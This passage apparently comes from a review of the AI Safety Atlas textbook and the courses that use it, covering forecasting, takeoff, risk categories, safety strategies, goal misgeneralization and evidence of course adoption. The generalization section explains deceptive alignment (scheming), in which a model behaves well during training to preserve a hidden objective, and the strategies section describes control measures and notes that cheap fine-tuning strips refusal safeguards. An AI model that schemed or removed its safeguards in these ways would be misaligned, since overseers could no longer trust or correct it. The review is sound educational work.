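The 2023 post explains part of the difference. In it, markov assumed about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, each firing about once a second, and counted each firing as one operation. That gives 10¹⁵ operations a second and 10²⁴ over the whole period, which is about 12 times the product of the later inputs but still 1,000 times less than 10²⁷. Uncertainty about the brain's speed can't explain the rest, since even the highest rate in the post, 10¹⁷ operations a second, gives only 10²⁶. Epoch also gives 10²⁷ without showing the multiplication. The missing factor doesn't seem to be an allowance for machines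 being less efficient than brains, since Epoch treats that inefficiency as a reason to think 10²⁷ is too low.

With a weight of 5%, the lifetime anchor has little effect on the final forecast. The mistake matters more for students who do the calculation themselves. Google's PaLM model, which the chapter uses for comparison, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, nearly 30 times the result they would get, so they could reasonably conclude that transformative AI was overdue. CeSIA kept the discussion of this anchor in an appendix to the Atlas, with the same median and weight.

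### What went wrong with the forecast

The chapter reports Cotra's 2020 result as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. By 2026 even that looked late to many people. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes a discussion in which estimates ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and explains fairly specifically what the original error was.

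Cotra had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices quite well. Her big mistake was to underestimate how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would halve every two to three years, an efficiency gain of roughly 1.3 times a year. The measured rate was about 3 times a year. She had relied mostly on one study of image recognition, adjusted its rate downwards, and said this was the part she had "spent the least time thinking about". For the lifetime anchor, she also limited the total improvement in algorithms by 2100 to a factor of about 100, which they would reach in just over four years at the measured rate.

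*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the expected growth in effective compute from hardware, spending and algorithms combined at 3.6 times a year, and the actual growth at 10.7 times. Going from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ operations to 10³⁴, near the medium-horizon anchor, would take about 20 years at the first rate and under 11 at the second. This calculation leaves out Cotra's assumption that growth would slow, but it shows how one bad estimate could shift the answer by about a decade. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, the result was AGI in 2030. That date is still a forecast, and the anchors themselves could be wrong.

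In their list of trends, Grey and Segerie give a better estimate of algorithmic progress than Cotra's, with the compute needed for a given performance falling by a factor of 3 each year. But in the section on anchors, they repeat her estimate of a doubling every two to three years without mentioning the conflict. They do include several criticisms, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an unexpected breakthrough could make the whole calculation irrelevant, and the old joke that AGI is always 30 years away. A student could learn all of these without noticing that Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was the most damaging assumption.

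### Takeoff and experts' predictions

Timelines concern when powerful AI arrives, and takeoff concerns what happens next. The chapter describes takeoff by its speed, its continuity, how similar the AI systems are, and its polarity. A slow takeoff lasts years or decades and leaves time to correct mistakes, while a fast one might take days or hours. Progress is continuous if it follows earlier trends, even if it is fast, and discontinuous if capabilities jump well beyond those trends. In a unipolar takeoff, one AI or organisation gets far ahead of everyone else, while in a multipolar one, several stay close together. A fast takeoff is more likely to be unipolar because competitors have less time to catch up.

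If most AI systems are adapted copies of one foundation model, they may cooperate easily, but a fault in the original could appear in all of them.

The rewrite improved the arguments about causes by adding Davidson's feedback loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more computing power and also does some of the research that improves the next AI. It also added the idea of an overhang, where hardware or data piles up unused until better software suddenly puts it to use. Some people use this to argue against pausing AI development, since chips would accumulate during the pause. Grey and Segerie reply that manufacturers might make fewer chips if data centres stopped buying them, though a short pause could just lead to stockpiling.

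But the rewrite dropped a useful definition from the 2023 post. Paul Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is whether the world economy doubles over several years before it first doubles within one year. The 2023 post also explained that Yudkowsky disagreed because he expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful before it had much effect on the economy. Without such a test, it's hard to know what would count as evidence for either side, because "years or even decades" is a wide range.

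Experts' predictions appear in an appendix:

| Source | Prediction in the 2024 chapter |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | General-purpose AI in perhaps 20 years or less |
| Yoshua Bengio | Human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| Demis Hassabis | A few years, maybe a decade |
| Yann LeCun | Clearly not in the next 5 years |
| Survey of AI researchers | Median of 2049 for human-level AI |
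| Metaculus, a forecasting site | Weakly general systems in 2027, general systems in 2032 |

The chapter does not date the personal quotations, so a reader must open the links to learn when "the next 5 years" began. Compared with the range of opinion in 2026, the survey's forecasts now look late, while those of Metaculus and Hassabis look close to the middle. The survey's respondents also expected AI to replace AI researchers later than they expected it to perform all human tasks, which is inconsistent if AI research is a human task. Grey and Segerie noticed this, and noted that the respondents seemed unaware that AI could already transcribe speech and write school essays.

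### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risks

The planned chapter on risks never joined the sequence, but it clearly existed by May 2024. Segerie's strategies post calls it "the last chapter", recaps part of it and links to a full draft of the textbook. Readers of the sequence therefore probably had to go to the draft to read about the risks that motivate the rest of the book.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) divides the risks by where the harm comes from. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for example to design a pathogen. In misalignment, the system fails in a way nobody intended, and reward hacking is a mild example. Systemic risks come from AI's interaction with other complex systems, such as an economy, and can arise without a criminal or a faulty model. For example, if every company in the world relied on one firm's model, an outage or a change in the model's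 political leanings could affect them all.

The division is useful because the three kinds of risk need different remedies. Checking customers' identities may stop a terrorist from using a model, but it won't fix a model with the wrong goals. But real accidents won't always fit one category. A company that rushes out a badly tested model because its rivals are about to release theirs has both a systemic problem and a misaligned model. The Atlas accounts for this overlap by treating competitive pressure as a factor that worsens all three kinds of risk.

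Students are most likely to encounter alarming results from other fields when they read about misuse, so caveats matter there. One reader complained that a talk on the chapter had left out caveats from two biosecurity studies.

### Strategies for making AI safer

Segerie wrote the strategies post because he had seen no major breakthrough in alignment over the previous year and wanted to consolidate what he knew. He was more optimistic about misuse and systemic risks, where he thought people already had a pretty good idea of what to do.

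Segerie's first strategy against misuse of the most dangerous future models is to keep them on the developer's computers and let customers use them only through a monitored connection, or API. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities, check who their customers are, watch for suspicious use and protect the model from theft. Releasing a model openly removes these controls. Training it to refuse harmful requests before release doesn't help much. He cites studies in which a few hundred euros' worth of further training removed such safeguards.

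The second strategy, defence acceleration, assumes that dangerous models will spread anyway. Its best-known advocate is Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The aim is to develop protective technology faster than attackers can develop weapons, for instance by using AI to find and fix security holes in open-source software. This strategy avoids concentrating power in a few companies, but nobody knows whether defence can keep up, and developers can't recall a model once they release it. For models that are already widespread, such as those that make sexual deepfakes, Segerie sees no purely technical solution and recommends making the harmful uses illegal.

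For misalignment, he distinguishes alignment from control. Control aims to prevent harm even if a system's goals are wrong, by monitoring the system, restricting it or keeping a way to switch it off. Redwood Research has argued that control could work for systems of roughly human ability even if superintelligence would require alignment. For systemic risks, the main proposals are governance and a better safety culture among developers.

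No single measure seems sufficient, so Grey and colleagues recommend layers of safeguards. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get through all three. But safeguards often fail together. Someone who steals a model avoids the identity checks, monitoring and usage limits all at once, so these count as one layer against theft. The argument for layers is strongest when they rely on different things, such as a monitored API combined with better screening by the laboratories that make DNA.

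It is also hard to tell whether any of this is working. Developers can measure a model's speed much more easily than its truthfulness. Many of the feared failures might appear only in more advanced systems, so good behaviour today is weak evidence about later models. Segerie's example is RLHF, which made chatbots much better behaved. He notes that researchers still disagreed about whether it had helped safety overall, since it could also make a deceptive model harder to recognize.

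## The AI Safety Atlas and its use in courses, 2024 to 2026

In their 2024 grant application on Manifund, Segerie and Grey estimated that the textbook was about half finished and that a good final version would take another six months. They had already worked on it for seven or eight months without funding.

The money came from Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. Kidd had a budget from Manifund to give away. He thought student groups needed courses they could run without much preparation, and saw no reason for BlueDot and the Center for AI Safety to be the only suppliers. He also liked that Segerie had tried the text on students and that it would be free and open-source. He gave only the minimum the project needed to go ahead, because Grey could not start full-time work without six months of confirmed funding. Kidd didn't state the sum in his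 explanation, but he compared the grant to one of $7,800 the year before, when his budget was a fifth as large, which suggests about $39,000.

Kidd had doubts too. He didn't know Grey well, nor Vincent Corruble, the Sorbonne professor who had offered to proofread the book. He wondered whether the book should eventually become a wiki, expected it to need a permanent home, and advised the authors to find editors who knew AI governance and strategy. He also thought Open Philanthropy was unlikely to fund the project, but the authors later credited both Open Philanthropy and Kidd with paying for the first six months. How they split the cost is unclear. CeSIA wrote in late 2024 that the money had come mainly from Kidd, while the Atlas's introduction names only Open Philanthropy.

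CeSIA, which Segerie and his colleagues created in March 2024, became the textbook's permanent home. By the end of the year CeSIA had eight employees, who also advised the French government and tested safeguards for language models. Its head of policy, Charles Martinet, became a contributing author, which partly followed Kidd's advice about governance. By then the book was called the AI Safety Atlas, which Segerie considered "a much better name".

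The authors also built a website, partly to make the text citable and get academic credit for it. They write and collect comments in Google Docs, then export the text to the site. Readers can hover over a technical term to see a definition from AI Safety Info, and some charts show live forecasts from Metaculus. These charts don't go out of date as printed forecasts do, but someone still has to revise the text beside them when a forecast changes.

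### What the nine chapters added

The finished Atlas has nine chapters, one fewer than the authors had planned:

| Atlas chapter | Earlier version in the LessWrong sequence |
|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | The chapter of March 2024 |
| 2. Risks | None, only a draft elsewhere |
| 3. Strategies | Segerie's post of May 2024 |
| 4. Governance | None |
| 5. Evaluations | None |
| 6. Specification | Grey's reward chapter of October 2023 |
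| 7. Generalization | None |
| 8. Scalable Oversight | Segerie's three posts of 2023 |
| 9. Interpretability | None |

The 2024 version of the capabilities chapter described progress using the (t,n)-AGI scale. In the Atlas, Grey and colleagues instead treat capability, generality and autonomy as separate quantities that can each increase gradually. Under this approach, a pocket calculator does not count as any kind of AGI even though it is extremely capable at arithmetic, because it has almost no generality and no autonomy. But three quantities are harder to remember than one, and forecasters have to specify which one they are predicting.

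Governance was the last chapter in the 2024 plan and is now the fourth, before any of the technical ones. It begins by explaining that AI is hard to regulate because new abilities can appear unexpectedly, faults may show up only after release, and models spread quickly. It then covers what governments and companies can control, such as chips and training data, and who can act. Companies can write their own safety rules, countries can pass laws like the EU's AI Act, and groups of countries can negotiate agreements.

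The evaluations chapter connects these rules to technical work. For example, a company that promises stronger security once a model can help with a cyberattack needs a test to know when the model can do so. The chapter separates tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do, and covers control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would hold against an uncooperative model.

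The interpretability chapter is mostly about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's parts produce its behaviour. Some methods, such as probing, only observe the network. Researchers train a small classifier to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. Other methods, such as activation patching, involve changing the internal activity. Researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes. If it does, that is better evidence that the activity matters. The chapter's introduction is fairly cautious, in keeping with Segerie's earlier criticism, and describes interpretability as one tool among several.

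The authors planned a tenth chapter on agent foundations, but the book still lacks it. The chapter was meant to cover decision theory, logical induction (how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) and embedded agency (how to reason about a world that one is part of). By early 2025 it had become a low priority. In that year's funding request, also on Manifund, it appears only in the most expensive of four budgets, after new chapters on cooperation between AI systems and on cybersecurity. That may well be the right order for a book that most courses use to teach machine learning students, but readers who want the mathematical theory still need another source.

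### Goal misgeneralization

The generalization chapter fills what was probably the worst gap in the sequence. Unlike reward misspecification, goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is right.

Suppose developers train an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end earn the same reward, so training does not distinguish between them. The developers then move the coin to the middle. One agent might fall into the first pit because it had only memorized the old levels. Another might jump over every pit, run past the coin and stop at the far end.

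The first agent has lost its ability through ordinary overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The second has kept its ability but uses it for the wrong goal. Grey and colleagues treat these failures separately because skill and goals can carry over to new situations independently of each other. The second failure is more worrying in a powerful system, because an agent that competently pursues something nobody wanted could do a lot of harm, while one that falls into a pit does little.

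The chapter uses a loss landscape to explain why this happens. Each point in the landscape is one possible setting of all the network's parameters, and the height is the error on the training data. Training moves downhill, but a large network has many low points with nearly the same training error, and the networks at those points can behave differently once the situation changes. Where training ends up may depend on its starting point, the order of its examples, and inductive biases, which are a training method's built-in tendency to reach some solutions rather than others.

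The chapter then covers learned optimizers, networks that run their own search for actions that serve some objective. Inner alignment is the problem of making that objective match the one the developers trained for. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment or scheming, a system with a different objective understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training will not change its objective, which it can act on later. Good behaviour in training would be poor evidence that a system is not scheming, so the chapter links the problem to both evaluations and interpretability.

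A machine learning researcher quoted on the AI Safety Atlas home page found the explanations of these two problems particularly helpful. In early 2025 the authors described the chapter as adequate but said that it drew mainly on a few papers from DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted to add more experiments and more of the general machine learning literature, and to separate scheming more clearly from situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Confusion between terms like these was one of their original complaints about other people's courses.

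### The Center for AI Safety's textbook

The closest competitor is still Dan Hendrycks's textbook. Segerie and Grey say that it covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection and alignment and robustness in another, whereas the Atlas has whole chapters on evaluations, interpretability, specification, generalization and oversight. Hendrycks gives much more space than the Atlas does to safety engineering, complex systems and collective action problems, where everyone would gain from cooperating but each person has a reason not to. His book also assumes no background in AI.

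This comparison comes from a funding request, so it concentrates on subjects the Atlas covers at greater length. The request also lists systems theory and multi-agent alignment as possible future chapters, which implies that Hendrycks covers them better. Hendrycks is probably the better starting point for someone who wants to understand why competing companies cut corners, while someone about to begin technical research will get more out of the Atlas, particularly on proposed solutions.

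### How courses use it

In early 2025 the authors gave these figures for the number of students using the text each year:

| Course | Students a year |
|---|---|
| ML4Good | 250 |
| ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay | about 100 |
| AI Safety Collab | about 80 |
| University of British Columbia (UBC), Vancouver | 30 to 50 |

The course figures add up to between 460 and 480, which fits the authors' total of more than 400. They also wrote that over 400 students had adopted the materials "in just six months", but the course figures are annual. More than half of the students came from ML4Good, which Segerie founded, and another fifth from the Turing Seminar, which he teaches. Independent demand was therefore closer to 120 students a year, though the authors had spent nothing on marketing.

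AI Safety Collab, a programme of the European Network for AI Safety in which local groups run the same course, then grew quickly. The Atlas's *AI Safety Courses* page lists a later cohort of 236 people in more than 30 countries, about three times the earlier annual figure. The page lists 31 completed courses, but these aren't all separate programmes. It marks five of the local courses as part of AI Safety Collab, so their students may also be counted in its cohorts. The list also includes the first ML4Good camp, which may not have used the text, since Segerie dates ML4Good to 2022, a year before the first chapter came out.

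The courses cover the book on different timetables. AI Safety Collab runs for eight weeks, followed by an optional four-week project. The Turing Seminar has seven two-hour sessions and a project, and UBC has run a seven-week reading group. ML4Good runs as an intensive camp of about ten days. To earn a certificate, students commonly have to attend at least 80% of the sessions, read the textbook, take part in discussions and submit a project or equivalent.

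Reading the whole Atlas in eight weeks would be hard. It is more than 600 pages long, according to its authors, or about 75 pages a week. At 300 words a page and the reading speed the textbook gives for newcomers, that would take nearly four hours a week, more than twice what AISF listed for its early weeks. Most courses presumably assign only parts of it. The one-page summaries planned in 2024 would help by letting students skip a section and still follow the rest.

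Most chapters also have a facilitation guide with discussion questions. Camille Berger, who co-led the Turing Seminar while the authors were still developing the Atlas, wrote on Manifund that the guide "did most of the heavy-lifting". These guides could be as important for adoption as the text, because a student who volunteers to run a reading group may know only slightly more than the participants, and good questions save a lot of preparation. Facilitators from 13 university groups had separately asked for discussion guides, PDFs and printed copies.

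### What the ratings can tell us

The authors ask readers to rate each chapter's quality, clarity and individual sections, and how well they think they understood it. Newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5, and older ones 3.7. The target was 4.5 for both understanding and how likely readers were to recommend the text.

They don't report how many people gave ratings, so it's hard to tell whether the gap is due to chance. If individual ratings typically vary by about one point around the average, then with 20 ratings for the newer chapters and 20 for the older ones, a gap of half a point is about 1.6 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 100 ratings of each, it is about 3.5 times, and chance becomes a poor explanation. Even then, it would be hard to know whether readers preferred the writing or found evaluations a more interesting subject than reward functions.

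The best-known figure is from the 2024 application, which reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred the draft to BlueDot's materials. Again, it gave no sample size. If nine out of ten people preferred the draft, the true share among similar participants could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. If 90 out of 100 did, the range would be roughly 82% to 95%. The camp's founder had also co-written the draft, and it is unclear whether the participants had read much of BlueDot's course. The result is still encouraging, since a small or friendly sample would rarely produce 90% if most people disliked the text.

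The comments under the 2025 funding request are weaker evidence. Nearly all of the 13 commenters praised the Atlas or its authors, but at least five had co-taught the seminar, worked with CeSIA or helped with the book.

Repeat use is more convincing. AI Safety Collab and the UBC group both chose the Atlas again after trying it, when they could have gone back to a free list of links. An organiser who has watched a group struggle with a text for two months has a strong reason not to use it again. But organisers also value convenience, so they might reuse a book with ready-made questions even if students learned no more from it.

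None of these figures measures learning. Readers' ratings of their own understanding are a poor substitute for a test, because an explanation that is easy to follow can make people feel they understand more than they do. A student could read the 2024 chapter's discussion of biological anchors without difficulty and rate it highly without noticing its arithmetic mistake.

This lack of evidence is normal for the field. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes that train people for AI safety careers, including BlueDot and MATS. None had published any comparison group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She recommends comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, because the two groups probably differ little in ability. Programmes already have the application scores, and the later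 careers of both groups are mostly public. Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to speed up talented people's careers, and that its most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

ML4Good was not among the 17, but the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment. The assessment included a survey response rate and a full cost per outcome. It had no comparison group, but ML4Good said it would aim to add one for its next cohort.

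A comparison of accepted and rejected applicants would measure the effect of a whole camp, including its teachers and the friends people make there. Testing the textbook alone would be simpler. AI Safety Collab could randomly assign half of its groups to the Atlas and half to a list of links, then give everyone the same test at the end. With 236 people, the trial could usually detect a difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation if everyone took the test. In practice it would be less sensitive, because some people would drop out and members of the same group influence one another. It would still be cheap, and nobody would lose a place on the course.

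### Keeping the book up to date

A copy of the site from September 2025 lists the specification chapter as last updated on 1 December 2023. In the 21 months between, developers had greatly expanded their use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, and misspecified rewards cause trouble in this kind of training. The chapter's basic definitions hold up well, but a student would have had to find the newer evidence elsewhere.

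The authors knew about this. Their early 2025 request put specification among the four chapters to update first, together with strategies, generalization and interpretability. They estimated that each section would take at least 20 hours, and each chapter has three to five sections. Revising all nine chapters would therefore take between 540 and 900 hours, or about three to five months of one person's full-time work, before counting any new chapters. The project had one full-time person, Grey, who also maintained the website. The authors offered donors four budgets:

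| Budget | Main work |
|---|---|
| €47,000 for 6 months | Update four chapters, make at least one video |
| €94,000 for 12 months | Update all nine, add a chapter on cooperation between AI systems, make at least four videos |
| €134,000 for 12 months | Also a chapter on cybersecurity, a Chinese translation and paid facilitators |
| €183,000 for 12 months | Also a chapter on agent foundations, more translations and facilitation rounds |

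It is unclear how much of this they received. The specification chapter's old date suggests that at least one of the four priority updates had not happened by September.

Their longer-term answer was to use AI for part of the reading. They began building a system that searches hundreds of papers, blog posts, podcast transcripts, think-tank reports and other courses, and helps them turn the material into explanations. By early 2025 they had used it for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. One student liked the number of real examples and the citations that followed them, but this feedback doesn't show whether the summaries were accurate. Someone still has to check each claim against its source, which is slow. For audio, the authors had tried AI-generated recordings and concluded that a person needed to review them.

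If the system didn't work well enough, they expected to have to narrow the book's scope considerably or pay for more researchers and editors. They also warned that by attempting a textbook, videos, a teaching platform and translations at once, they risked "doing nothing well enough to matter". The warning seems to apply to the request itself, since even its smallest budget included video and software alongside the chapter updates. For a team of one, the most useful work was probably correcting and updating the chapters that hundreds of students were already reading.

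The project has shown signs of activity since then. In his March 2026 CV, Segerie lists two papers that he and Grey wrote in 2025, on the risks of AI and on safety evaluations, which are both subjects of Atlas chapters (Segerie, 2026). He also says that more than 1,000 students have used the Atlas. If that is a total since 2024, it is about what two years at the early 2025 rate would produce, which suggests steady use more than rapid growth. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, still listed the Atlas as active in July 2026.

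CeSIA's priorities have moved towards policy. Segerie describes a team of seven working on French, European and international AI governance. Much of the international work is a campaign for red lines, limits on AI that no country or company should cross. In a separate request on Manifund, CeSIA sought funding for that campaign: $150,000 for the first half of 2026, and about $400,000 for the full year. The full-year figure is roughly twice the largest budget it had proposed for the Atlas. CeSIA announced in *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026) that it was hiring again in May 2026. The camps that supplied most of the book's early readers have also continued. ML4Good (2026) advertised four more in Europe for the summer, now eight days long, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy.
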